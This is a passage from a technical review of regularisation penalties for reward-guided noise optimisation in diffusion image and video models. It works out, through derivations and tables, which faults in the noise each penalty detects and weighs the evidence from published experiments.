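Without shuffling, the test would have detected the ramp, because neighbouring entries of a sorted vector are nearly equal. With $k = 2$, the mean product within a pair is close to 1 when it should be close to 0, so $M_2$ is about 1 and $\log p_2$ is about $-34{,}800$, as low as for the zero vector. Shuffling separates the neighbouring entries, so the test no longer detects the pattern.

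In fact, the shuffled test uses little even of the values. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the entries and $s$ the average of their squares. In a random arrangement with $k = 2$, both members of the average pair are close to $\mu$, both mean squares are close to $s$, and the mean product is close to $\mu^2$. So, apart from random terms of order $1/\sqrt m$,

$$M_1 \approx \sqrt2\,|\mu|, \qquad M_2 \approx |s - 1| + \mu^2.$$

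For large $n$, the penalty therefore depends mainly on the mean and the mean square. The mean square is the squared norm divided by $n$, so this amounts to penalising both the norm and the mean.

A checkerboard with equal numbers of +1 and −1 passes because its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. Its expected penalty is slightly lower than that of genuine noise because neither average varies.

Less artificial patterns can pass as well:

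- **Opposite shifts.** Raising one of the latent's four channels by 0.05 throughout the 50 noise vectors and lowering another by the same amount leaves the overall mean unchanged and adds only 0.00125 to the mean square, far too little to matter. Yet the average of each shifted channel is more than 22 standard deviations from where it should be.
- **A shift in one step.** Raising only one of the 50 noise vectors by 0.05 moves its own average by 6.4 standard deviations, but changes the overall mean by just 0.001, less than one standard deviation.

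Such patterns may or may not help an optimiser raise a reward. If they do, the calculation shows that this penalty would do little to stop the optimiser from using them.

The gradient has the same limitation. Because $f$ treats all positions alike, its gradient is the same at any two entries with equal values. Following the gradient of $f$ from a checkerboard would change the two values, but the result would always be a pattern of two values.

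Hwang and colleagues tried something close to this on FLUX, a one-step image model. They started from a checkerboard latent and optimised it with several penalties, including PRNO, but no reward. PRNO brought the latent's values and frequency spectrum closer to those of Gaussian noise, but left visible structure in the latent and unnatural textures in the image. The derivation is consistent with the remaining structure but doesn't explain the improved spectrum, which depends on the order of the values, so something other than the averaged formula must have caused that improvement.

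One possible explanation is randomness in the optimisation. A sample of 100 permutations pushes equal entries by slightly different amounts, and over many steps these differences could scramble a pattern. Chang, Lascheit and colleagues (2026) guarded against this kind of effect in *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* by tuning each learning rate when they compared penalties, to separate the penalty's effect from randomness in the optimiser. Another possibility is that the released code differs from the formula, for example by also scoring the original order. It does differ in one setting, as Hwang and colleagues report a default of $k = 4$, while Tang and colleagues recommend $k = 2$.

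### Choosing the settings

Tang and colleagues varied three settings in an experiment that rewarded darker images for prompts of the form "white animal". They tracked the reward and a consistency score, which measures how well the image still fits its prompt.

For the subvector dimension, $k = 2$ and $k = 10$ did better than $k = 1$ and $k = 100$. Their explanation for the poor result at $k = 100$ is that it leaves too few subvectors for the bounds to be accurate. The formulas bear this out. For the 819,200 entries of the worked example, the same faults give very different bounds:

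| $k$ | Subvectors $m$ | $p_1$ for a shift of 0.01 | $\log p_2$ for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 819,200 | $3.3 \times 10^{-18}$ | −69,900 |
| 2 | 409,600 | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | −34,800 |
| 10 | 81,920 | 0.033 | −6,660 |
| 100 | 8,192 | 1 | −377 |

These figures count only the shift, not random variation in the mean. At $k = 100$, the mean test gives no penalty to a shift that would occur in genuine noise less than once in $10^{17}$ draws.

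The result for $k = 1$ is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check on the covariance between entries, since subvectors of one entry give only the mean and the mean square. But random shuffling reduces the test at $k = 2$ to nearly the same two quantities. The strength of the penalty could also explain the result, because moving from $k = 2$ to $k = 1$ at the same $\gamma$ roughly doubles the penalty for both faults in the table. The ablation would need to rescale $\gamma$ for each $k$ to separate the two explanations. The covariance explanation would make sense if the code also scored the original order, because $k = 2$ would then detect correlated neighbours and $k = 1$ would not.

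Larger subvectors can in principle reveal relationships between entries further apart, provided the entries stay in order. Hwang and colleagues note that a small $k$ misses long-range correlations, but the time and memory needed for the covariance grow in proportion to $nk$.

The number of permutations made little difference as long as it was large enough, and Tang and colleagues chose 100. The derivation predicts this, since every random arrangement of a long vector gives almost the same result. At $k = 1$ the permutations have no effect, because neither statistic depends on the order.

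The weight $\gamma$ mattered more. Raising it made samples less likely to leave the distribution but slowed the rise in reward. Tang and colleagues recommend tuning it for each reward and prompt, using a few samples and a few optimisation steps. This extra work is needed because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how strongly the reward pushes the noise away from its typical range.

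### The repeated block

The vector $z = [z_0, z_0, z_0, z_0]$ gave a poor picture of a duck. Tang and colleagues attribute the vector's low $P(z)$ to the high covariance that repetition creates between entries. That covariance exists, but the formula can hardly detect it, because after a random shuffle of 819,200 entries, only one or two of the 409,600 pairs would be expected to contain two copies of the same number.

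Keeping the original order would not help either if each pair consists of neighbours. The copies of an entry are 204,800 places apart, and the two neighbours in a pair are still independent.

The repetition affects $P(z)$ indirectly, because only a quarter of the entries are independent and the overall mean therefore varies twice as much as it should. With 100 permutations, a typical $P(z)$ would be roughly 0.15 for a repeated block and 0.25 for genuine noise, but the two ranges overlap too much for the indicator to separate them reliably. About 7% of repeated blocks would fall below 0.01 by chance, compared with fewer than 0.3% of genuine noise draws.

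So the low value that Tang and colleagues report for one such vector could be due to chance, or to a version of the test that differs from the formula. If the code scored the original order and paired each entry with the one half a vector away, every pair would contain two identical entries. $M_2$ would then be about 1, and $P(z)$ would be effectively zero. Either way, this example is weak evidence that the shuffled test can detect repetition.

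### Reading the indicator

$P(z)$ is the smallest of 200 bounds, two for each permutation, so it tends to be low even for genuine noise, which typically scores only about 0.25. It should therefore not be read as a probability.

A very low value is still strong evidence. For Gaussian noise, each bound falls to $\varepsilon$ or below with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that any of the 200 does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

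$$\Pr[P(z) \le \varepsilon] \le 2q\,\varepsilon = 200\,\varepsilon.$$

This holds even though the permutations reuse the same entries, as long as they are drawn without regard to $z$. Under this bound, a value of 0.01 is therefore inconclusive by itself, but the value of $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ in the worked example would occur in fewer than one in a million genuine draws.

A low $P(z)$ means that $z$ lies in a region that random sampling almost never reaches, but it does not necessarily mean the image is bad. When $P(z)$ collapsed during the optimisation of the black duck for brightness, the overall mean or mean square of the noise had probably changed, since the shuffled formula responds to little else.

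A high value means only that these two averages are about right. Chang and colleagues explain more generally that noise can match a few global moments, such as the mean and variance, and still have strong spatial structure. A diffusion network processes its input as a grid, so the position of each number matters. A penalty has to compare entries in their original positions to reliably detect a ramp, a checkerboard or a repeated block.

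## Which other properties of random noise can be enforced?

Gaussian noise has a predictable length, a predictable mix of large and small entries, and no pattern in their order. Researchers have proposed penalties to enforce each of these properties. Most methods include a check on length because it is the simplest, but only a check on order can detect entries arranged in a ramp or a checkerboard.

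### Length

The density of the norm peaks on the shell where ordinary noise lies. The norm penalty is the negative logarithm of this density:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(z) = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} - (d-1)\log\|z\| + \text{const}, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(z) = \left(1 - \frac{d-1}{\|z\|^2}\right) z.$$

*Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) uses this density to interpolate between two noise vectors. A straight line would leave the shell, so the method searches for a path along which the norm stays probable. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same density as a penalty for noise optimisation. According to Hwang and colleagues, ReNO, a 2024 method that optimises the noise of one-step image models, does the same. The formula printed in *D-Flow* has the wrong sign, so minimising it as printed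 would drive the noise off the shell. Hwang and colleagues print it correctly.

The gradient is a multiple of $z$, so following it changes the length of $z$ but not its direction. Every vector of the same norm gets the same penalty, whatever pattern it contains.

Faint stripes can escape a penalty on the norm, just as a small constant shift does. Any fixed pattern is nearly perpendicular to a typical draw of $d$-dimensional noise. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a pattern of length $a$ therefore raises the norm by only about $a^2/(2\sqrt d)$, even though it shifts the noise by $a$ standard deviations in the pattern's direction.

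Ben-Hamu and colleagues treat the penalty as optional, arguing that noise optimisation already favours realistic samples. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the sample with respect to the noise, a small step of size $\tau$ that reduces a cost $\mathcal{L}$ changes the sample by $-\tau\, J J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. They show that $J J^\top$ favours the directions in which the data vary most, so the sample tends to move along the data rather than away from them. Their analysis assumes a network trained to zero loss. Real networks have errors that training does little to limit outside the shell, so the result does not remove the need for a penalty.

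### The sizes of the entries

Hwang and colleagues treat the $d$ entries of $z$ as $d$ draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian and compare their moments, the averages of their powers, with the theoretical values. The odd moments of a standard Gaussian are zero and the even ones are 1, 3, 15 and so on. No other distribution has the same full set of moments. The penalty for the moment of order $n$ is

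$$\mathcal{L}_n(z) = \left|\; \left|\frac1d \sum_{i=1}^d z_i^{\,n}\right|^{1/n} - \mu_n^{1/n} \;\right|,$$

where $\mu_n$ is the Gaussian value. Taking the $n$-th root puts all the moments on the scale of the entries themselves.

Three older penalties fit into this framework:

- **The norm penalty.** $\mathcal{L}_2$ equals $|\,\|z\|/\sqrt d - 1\,|$, so it depends only on the norm. Near the shell, the norm penalty is approximately $d\,\mathcal{L}_2^2$ plus a constant.
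- **The KL penalty.** Variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model, use the formula $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1)$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries. The formula is zero exactly when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, which is also when $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are both zero. It compares the entries of one vector with a Gaussian, so it is not the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model.
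- **The kurtosis penalty.** This is the squared difference between 3 and the average of $((z_i - \mu)/\sigma)^4$. If $\mathcal{L}_1$, $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_4$ are all zero, this penalty is zero too.

A kurtosis penalty does not constrain the mean or standard deviation of the noise, because the formula for kurtosis subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. An optimiser could double every entry or add 5 to each without changing the penalty.

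The fourth moment can distinguish some vectors from Gaussian noise when the first two moments cannot. Take a vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is close to 0 and its mean square is exactly 1, so the norm and KL penalties do not detect it. Its fourth moment is 1, whereas the expected value for standard Gaussian noise is 3. For a Gaussian draw with 16,384 entries, the fourth moment has a standard deviation of 0.077, so this vector is 26 standard deviations below the expected value.

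In their experiments, however, Hwang and colleagues use only the first two moments and a check on the spectrum. They found this combination sufficient in practice, but the vector of random signs would pass it.

The moment penalties cost little, since their computing time grows in proportion to $d$. None of them depends on the order of the entries.

### The power spectrum

To check the order, Hwang and colleagues use the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into oscillations of different frequencies:

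$$\hat z_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} z_t\, e^{-2\pi i\, jt/d}, \qquad j = 0, \dots, d-1.$$

The magnitude $|\hat z_j|$ measures how strongly $z$ oscillates at frequency $j$, and its square is the power at that frequency. Gaussian noise is white, meaning its expected power is the same at every frequency (here 1). A smooth ramp has nearly all its power at low frequencies, while a vector that alternates between +1 and −1 has all of it at the highest frequency.

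The spectrum also contains information about correlations at every distance. Let $c_\ell$ be the average product of entries that are $\ell$ places apart, counting past the end of the vector back to the start. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, use the standard identity

$$c_\ell = \frac1d \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} |\hat z_j|^2\, e^{2\pi i\, j\ell/d}.$$

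If the power is equal at all frequencies, the sum is zero for every nonzero $\ell$. A single transform can therefore test for repetition at any distance, whereas the covariance test in PRNO compares only entries in the same subvector.

#### Why average over 16 frequencies?

Hwang and colleagues rejected the obvious penalty, the negative log density of each magnitude, because it would remove the natural variation between frequencies. For Gaussian noise, nearly all the magnitudes have density $2re^{-r^2}$, with mean $\sqrt\pi/2 \approx 0.886$ and standard deviation 0.46. The density is highest at $r = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, so this penalty would push every magnitude towards 0.707.

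Setting the magnitude at every frequency to 0.707 repeats, one frequency at a time, the mistake of maximising the density of the whole vector. It would also reduce the norm of the noise for Stable Diffusion from 128 to 90.5, because a magnitude of 0.707 means a power of 1/2, and the powers add up to the squared norm.

Hwang and colleagues instead divide the frequencies into batches of 16 and compare each batch's average magnitude with a target:

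$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}(z) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal B} \left|\; \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j \in b} |\hat z_j| - 0.875 \;\right|.$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the set of batches. Averaging 16 independent magnitudes reduces the standard deviation from 0.46 to about 0.12. The individual magnitudes can still vary, as long as the batch average is about right. The complete penalty is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2 + 25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$.

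Real noise has an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$ of about 0.09, not 0, because batch averages vary too. An optimiser can therefore lower the penalty by making the spectrum more even than that of real noise. PRNO avoids this problem by capping its bounds at 1, which leaves most ordinary draws unchanged. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low value of their loss does not guarantee that a vector is Gaussian.

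The choice of batches also matters. Hwang and colleagues describe them as random subsets of the frequencies, but Hwang and Sung write the same penalty with blocks of neighbouring frequencies. If an optimiser made the low frequencies 20% stronger and the high ones 20% weaker, the averages of random batches would hardly change because each batch would contain both kinds, while the averages of neighbouring blocks would differ from the target throughout the spectrum.

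#### The repeated block again

The spectral penalty can detect the repeated block $[z_0, z_0, z_0, z_0]$ if the entries stay in order. The repetition leaves power only at frequencies that are multiples of four, where the magnitudes are twice their usual size. In a block of 16 neighbouring frequencies, four magnitudes average 1.77 and the other twelve are zero, so the overall average is 0.44. The penalty is about 0.43, nearly five times its value for genuine noise.

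A penalty on the average power of each block would miss this fault. If four frequencies in a block have an average power of 4 and the other twelve have none, the block's average power is still 1, as in white noise. Averaging magnitudes works because, for a given total power, the average magnitude falls when the power is concentrated in a few frequencies.

#### Cost

The fast Fourier transform takes time of order $d \log d$. Hwang and colleagues contrast this with comparing every pair of entries directly, which takes time of order $d^2$. For FLUX, whose noise has 65,536 entries, the transform takes roughly one million operations, compared with 4.3 billion for the direct method.

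PRNO does not compare every pair, though, so it needs only on the order of $dk$ operations. With $k = 4$ and 100 permutations, that is about 26 million, so the spectral penalty still saves computation, but much less than if PRNO needed $d^2$ operations. The saving also has little effect on the total running time. Hwang and Sung measured 236 seconds for 200 optimisation steps on FLUX with the spectral penalty and 255 seconds with PRNO.

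### What shuffling does to the spectrum

Hwang and colleagues shuffle the vector at random before computing its spectrum, for the same reason as Tang and colleagues. They also prove that a flat spectrum brings PRNO's covariance statistic close to zero for an unshuffled vector, assuming correlations depend only on the distance between entries.

Shuffling removes the information about order that the spectral penalty was meant to use. If $\mu$ is the average entry and $s$ the average square, the expected power after a random shuffle is

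$$\mathbb{E}_\Pi\!\left[\,|\widehat{(\Pi z)}_j|^2\,\right] = \frac{d}{d-1}\,(s - \mu^2) \qquad \text{for every } j \neq 0.$$

Shuffling any pattern, such as a ramp or a checkerboard, makes its expected spectrum flat. The level of that spectrum depends only on the variance of the entries, which $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ already control.

Yet Hwang and colleagues report that their full penalty turned a checkerboard into something that looked like noise. As with PRNO, randomness in the optimisation or a difference between the code and the formula could explain this. Hwang and Sung's formula for the penalty includes no shuffle, and without the shuffle the penalty does detect patterns.

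### Three checks for video

Seo and colleagues combine three terms in StressDream, their method for steering video models towards rare events such as collisions. They maximise a weighted sum of

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{norm}} = -\left(\|z\| - \sqrt d\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{iso}} = -\frac1k\left\|\hat\Sigma - I_k\right\|_F^2, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{spec}} = -\frac1B \sum_{b=1}^B (\hat p_b - \bar p)^2.$$

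The norm term is nearly the same as the chi-density penalty near the shell. In the isotropy term, $\hat\Sigma$ is the averaged matrix $\frac1m\sum v_i v_i^\top$ from PRNO, computed from $m$ subvectors of length $k$ after shuffling. The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral term applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each slice of the unshuffled noise, groups the frequencies into $B$ bins, and penalises differences between the bins' average powers $\hat p_b$ and their overall mean $\bar p$.

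#### Why the norm was not enough

Seo and colleagues note that earlier methods had found a norm penalty sufficient to keep generated samples plausible, but they found further constraints important in practice for video models. They attribute this to the norm being only one of many statistics that optimisation can distort. They compared the terms one by one only on a small model with 1,024 noise entries, so the evidence for large video models is less direct.

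Simple arithmetic supports their explanation. Their driving model has 921,600 noise entries and a typical norm of 960. They limit each gradient to length 1 and take 20 steps of size 1, so they can move the noise by at most 20, or about 2% of its norm. If all 20 steps add the same fixed pattern, the noise ends up about 20 standard deviations from the mean in that direction, but its norm rises by only 0.2, less than a third of the norm's standard deviation. Stable Diffusion's noise has fewer entries, so the same change would raise its norm by 1.6, or more than two standard deviations. The norm therefore becomes a weaker check as the number of entries grows.

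#### What the other two terms add

Seo and colleagues intend the isotropy term to detect local correlations. But they shuffle the entries first, so the term has the same weakness as PRNO and depends mainly on the mean and mean square.

The isotropy term is also more useful when there are many more subvectors than entries per subvector. Seo and colleagues show that its expected penalty for genuine noise is $(k+1)/m$. This is 0.04 for the driving model, where $k = 192$ and $m = 4{,}800$, but 1.004 for their robot-arm model, where $k$ and $m$ are both 240. The zero vector has a penalty of exactly 1, so for the robot-arm model the isotropy term penalises it slightly less than genuine noise on average. This does no harm, because the norm term gives the zero vector a penalty of 11,520 after weighting, but the isotropy term contributes little.

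The spectral term is therefore the only one of the three that can detect patterns. It has two gaps of its own:

- It compares the bins with one another and not with the expected power of 1. The zero vector has equal power in every bin, namely none, and passes. The norm term covers this case.
- It transforms each slice separately. The driving model generates 25 frames, and copying one frame's noise into all the others would leave every slice white. No term checks for correlations between frames.

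The same gap applies to the repeated block in Stable Diffusion. If the noise is stored channel by channel, $[z_0, z_0, z_0, z_0]$ consists of four identical channels, each of which is ordinary white noise.

### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

A penalty competes with the reward, so a strong enough reward can outweigh it. One alternative is to move the noise back whenever it leaves an acceptable region.

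#### Rescaling

The simplest version multiplies $z$ by $\sqrt d/\|z\|$, which moves it to the nearest point on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Seo and colleagues do this whenever the norm differs from its typical value by more than 3, which is over four standard deviations. They also avoid momentum in the optimiser, because accumulated updates can easily move the noise off the shell. Rescaling sets the norm to exactly $\sqrt d$, but like the norm penalty it leaves the direction unchanged, so a striped vector remains striped.

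#### A set of noise-like vectors

Hwang and Sung define a much stricter set. For a real vector, the Fourier coefficients at frequencies $j$ and $d - j$ have the same magnitude and opposite phases, so half of them are redundant. They keep $d/2$ complex numbers $y_0, \dots, y_{d/2-1}$, where $y_j = \hat z_j$ for $j \ge 1$ and $y_0$ combines the two coefficients that are real numbers, $\hat z_0$ and $\hat z_{d/2}$. They then divide the $y_j$ into blocks of $B = 16$ neighbours and require each block to satisfy

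$$\sum_{j \in \text{block}} |y_j| = \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2} B, \qquad \sum_{j \in \text{block}} |y_j|^2 = B.$$

These are the expected values for Gaussian noise. FLUX has 2,048 such blocks, which gives 4,096 constraints. The constraints on power together fix the norm at $\sqrt d$. The constraints on magnitude keep a block's power from being concentrated in a few frequencies, because no $|y_j|$ can exceed 2.68 if both constraints hold. This bound also keeps the average entry within 3.8 standard deviations of zero, since $\hat z_0$ is proportional to that average.

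The nearest vector in the set can be computed directly. Within each block, the coefficients keep their phases, and every magnitude $|y_j|$ becomes $c\,\max(|y_j| - \lambda,\, 0)$. A formula gives the constants $c$ and $\lambda$ once the magnitudes are sorted. Including the Fourier transforms, the computation takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations, which accounted for 0.04% of the running time on FLUX.

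Block size is a compromise. Blocks of 8 keep every magnitude at or below 2.11, a strict limit, but they put the set further from real noise. A single block of 32,768 would let one magnitude reach 84.7, so a strong pattern would fit inside the set.

Real noise almost never lies exactly in the set, whatever the block size. The power in a block of 16 has a standard deviation of 4 around its mean of 16, but the set allows no variation. Hwang and Sung projected one million Gaussian draws of FLUX's size onto the set and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.988 between each draw and its projection. The projection therefore moved each vector by at most about 15% of its length.

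#### Projecting the gradient

The main use of this set is gradient preconditioning. At each step, Hwang and Sung compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise, replace it with the nearest vector in the set, and pass the result to the Adam optimiser. This method doesn't need a weight to balance the reward against a penalty.

The projected gradient still points uphill. Because the projection keeps every phase and never makes a magnitude negative, the angle between the original and projected gradients is always less than 90 degrees. A small enough step along the projected gradient therefore raises the reward. (Adam rescales each entry before taking the step, so this guarantee applies to the gradient that it receives and not to the step itself.)

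Projection changes the balance of frequencies. For example, a reward for brightness might produce a gradient with nearly all its power in the lowest frequencies. After projection, each of FLUX's 2,048 blocks has the same power, so the lowest-frequency block has only 1/2,048 of the total. The optimiser can no longer raise the reward by building up one smooth pattern in the noise.

Projecting the gradient does not force the noise itself into the set, and Hwang and Sung state that their method does not require the noise to be there. A sum of noise-like vectors can have the wrong length. If the projected gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction, roughly perpendicular to the starting noise, then moving the noise by half its norm makes it about 12% longer. For Stable Diffusion, the length would increase from 128 to 143, or by about 21 standard deviations.

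In their experiments, Hwang and Sung therefore go beyond the definition by projecting the noise as well as the gradient at every iteration. In an ablation, the gradient projection accounted for most of the gain in the target reward, while the noise projection improved held-out scores.

### Which faults each method detects

The table applies the formulas to five faulty vectors with 16,384 entries, the size of Stable Diffusion's starting noise:

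- the zero vector;
- an ordinary draw with 0.05 added to every entry, which moves the average by 6.4 standard deviations;
- independent entries of +1 or −1;
- an ordinary draw sorted from smallest to largest;
- a periodic pattern, made by giving the entries of an ordinary draw alternating signs while keeping their sizes.

"Yes" means that the fault raises the penalty well above its value for genuine noise or, in the last row, that the set excludes the fault by a wide margin. These are calculations from the published formulas, not experimental results.

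| Method | Zero vector | Constant shift | Random ±1 | Sorted draw | Periodic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | yes | no | no | no | no |
| KL penalty | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Kurtosis penalty | undefined | no | yes | no | no |
| PRNO, shuffled | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Two moments and spectrum, shuffled (Hwang and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The same, in the original order | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
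| Norm, isotropy and spectrum (Seo and colleagues) | yes | weakly | no | yes | yes |
| Noise-like set (Hwang and Sung) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The constant shift is hard for StressDream to detect because none of its three terms measures the mean directly. A shift affects a single frequency in each slice, and the spectral term averages that frequency with the others in its bin.

Random signs pass every test except kurtosis. Each Fourier coefficient is a weighted sum of thousands of entries, and such sums are close to Gaussian even when the entries are not, so the spectrum looks normal. Adding the fourth-moment penalty $\mathcal{L}_4$ to the two moments and the unshuffled spectrum would cover all five faults. This would add little computation, since $\mathcal{L}_4$ needs only one pass through the entries.

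## Do the penalties work in experiments?

A penalty's formula determines which faults it can detect, but finding out whether correcting those faults gives better pictures requires comparing runs with and without the penalty, preferably at the same reward. A penalty that only slowed the optimiser would also seem to protect the image if the runs were compared at the same number of steps.

### Bright pictures of black animals

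Tang and colleagues tested PRNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with rewards that contradict the prompt. One experiment used the prompt "black" followed by a random animal and rewarded brightness. The other used "white" followed by an animal and rewarded darkness, the negative of brightness. The animal's colour therefore makes over-optimisation easy to spot. Each reported curve averages 1,000 runs with different random seeds.

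Two scores measured how well the pictures still fitted their prompts. The CLIP score is the similarity between a picture and its prompt after a network called CLIP places both in a shared space. For the image-text matching score, a multimodal language model rates how well the picture fits the prompt.

With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly and both matching scores stayed higher throughout. The indicator $P(z)$ fell along with the matching scores without the penalty. Tang and colleagues give these results only as curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

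To compare runs at almost equal reward, the researchers picked two pairs of pictures, one of a black rabbit and one of a white chicken. In each pair, the animal from the unpenalised run matched its prompt less well. This is the right comparison, but two selected pairs are weak evidence when 1,000 runs were available. A count of animals with the correct colour would have been more convincing than either matching score.

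The penalty preserved the animal's colour, and the penalised pictures met both demands by changing the background, which became purely bright or purely dark. Tang and colleagues present this as a bonus, because earlier work had found that prompting alone could not produce such backgrounds and had fine-tuned the model to get them. But if Stable Diffusion hardly ever makes these pictures from ordinary noise, the penalised optimiser had also left the model's usual range, although the result happened to suit the user.

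### Rewards learned from human ratings

The second set of experiments used three rewards trained on human feedback: the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore. Tang and colleagues optimised one at a time and used the other two as held-out rewards.

The penalty mattered less when the aesthetic score was the target, because even without it, $P(z)$ fell much more slowly than it had for brightness. The penalty still stopped the two held-out rewards from falling, and it had no significant effect on speed.

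The scores below are for penalised runs, each optimising the reward in its column. Times are for a single A800 GPU.

| Method | Compute | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.1 |
| Noise optimisation | 1 minute per image | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.3 |
| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.2 |
| Noise optimisation | about 5 minutes per image | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.1 |
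| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.1 |
| DDPO (fine-tuning) | about 56 hours, once | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp (fine-tuning) | about 12 hours, once | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |

Five minutes of noise optimisation per picture nearly matches AlignProp's aesthetic score. But optimising about 144 pictures this way takes 12 hours, as long as fine-tuning, so noise optimisation doesn't save time for a user who wants many pictures.

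Best-of-N would compare better with noise optimisation on a short budget than it does in the table. Ten minutes is enough for about 300 samples, and one minute for about 30. If aesthetic scores are roughly Gaussian, the reported best-of-N score of 6.53 implies that the best of 30 samples would score about 6.2, which is higher than the 5.75 that noise optimisation reached in one minute. Noise optimisation gets ahead in that time only when its sampler is cut from 50 steps to 20, which raised its score to 6.77.

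These figures show that penalised noise optimisation can still reach high rewards, but they don't isolate the penalty's effect because the table has no unpenalised runs.

### What a held-out score can show

A falling held-out score is a useful warning of over-optimisation, but a stable or rising score is weaker evidence that the image is good, because the held-out reward may share a flaw with the reward being optimised.

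These measures are likely to share flaws. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the aesthetic predictor works from CLIP's image features, and the CLIP score uses the same family of networks, so a picture that misleads CLIP could raise all four. ImageReward, which the later experiments add, has a different backbone but also learned from human preferences. Most of the reward networks that Su and colleagues tested performed close to chance on spatial relations, so such scores might well not change if an optimised picture put the cat on the wrong side of the dog.

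Held-out scores can also fall for harmless reasons. A reward for attractive pictures may favour a painterly style that another reward scores lower, even if the subject is intact and the image has no artefacts.

The image experiments in this section rely on such scores and on sample pictures, with no human ratings. In each case, the people who designed a method also ran the comparison that favours it. The size of an effect and its consistency across settings therefore matter more than which method ranks first.

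### Seven runs on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues compared five penalties on the one-step model FLUX, along with runs that had no penalty. They optimised the aesthetic score for a set of animal prompts over 500 iterations and recorded two held-out rewards. The last of these iterations gave the following averages:

| Penalty | Aesthetic (target) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
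| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.296 |
| None | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.264 |
| KL | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.274 |
| PRNO | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.283 |
| Norm | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.288 |
| Kurtosis | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.292 |
| Two moments and spectrum | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.293 |

Except in the last row, the penalties barely changed the target reward, and all of them improved the held-out rewards. The moment-and-spectrum penalty improved them even at equal target reward, so its benefit did not come from slower optimisation. With this penalty, the aesthetic score reached 8.11 after 400 iterations, the same as in the unpenalised run after 500. At that score, ImageReward was 0.824 with the penalty and 0.346 without, and HPSv2 was 0.293 with it and 0.264 without.

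Most of the damage in the unpenalised run came early. After 100 iterations, the aesthetic score had made a fifth of its eventual gain, but ImageReward had dropped to 0.399, nearly 90% of its total fall. Stopping there would therefore have prevented little of the damage, at the expense of most of the reward gain.

The ranking of the penalties does not match what their formulas can detect. The kurtosis penalty ignores the length of the noise, its mean and the order of its entries, yet it came second on both held-out rewards. PRNO checks both the mean and the length but did worse than the norm penalty. The KL penalty also constrains both and was barely better than no penalty.

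One possible reason is that Hwang and colleagues rescaled the penalty's gradient at every step to match the size of the reward's gradient. Normally a penalty weakens as the noise approaches its target, and PRNO is designed to have almost no effect on ordinary noise. Rescaling removes this behaviour, since even a tiny gradient becomes as strong as the reward's. The experiment therefore compares the directions in which the penalties push more than the penalties as designed. The averages also have no error bars, so small gaps, such as 0.292 versus 0.293, may be due to chance.

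Hwang and colleagues ran a second experiment with PickScore as the target, on 60 prompts covering features such as shapes, textures and spatial relations. This time, optimisation without a penalty did no visible harm. ImageReward rose from 0.483 to 0.520 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288. Their own penalty raised both scores further, to 0.590 and 0.303, and PRNO raised them to 0.606 and 0.294. With the KL penalty, ImageReward fell to 0.413, which is worse than with no optimisation.

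They claim that their penalty scored highest on every measure in the aesthetic experiment, but their full results contain exceptions. PRNO and the norm penalty both had a higher ImageReward after 200 iterations, and the norm penalty still did after 300. Across both experiments, their penalty came first in 27 of 30 comparisons (three rewards at five checkpoints in each experiment).

### The weight matters as much as the formula

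All the penalties in that comparison had a weight of 2. Hwang and Sung later varied the weight for three of them, again on FLUX with the aesthetic score as the target. They measured these HPSv2 scores:

| Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.271 | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| PRNO | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Two moments and spectrum | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.287 | 0.293 |

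HPSv2 was 0.296 for unoptimised images and 0.268 for images optimised without a penalty. With PRNO, it rose with every increase in the penalty weight, from slightly below 0.268 to slightly above 0.296, and PickScore rose each time too. This consistent pattern is better evidence that the penalty caused the improvement than a single comparison would be.

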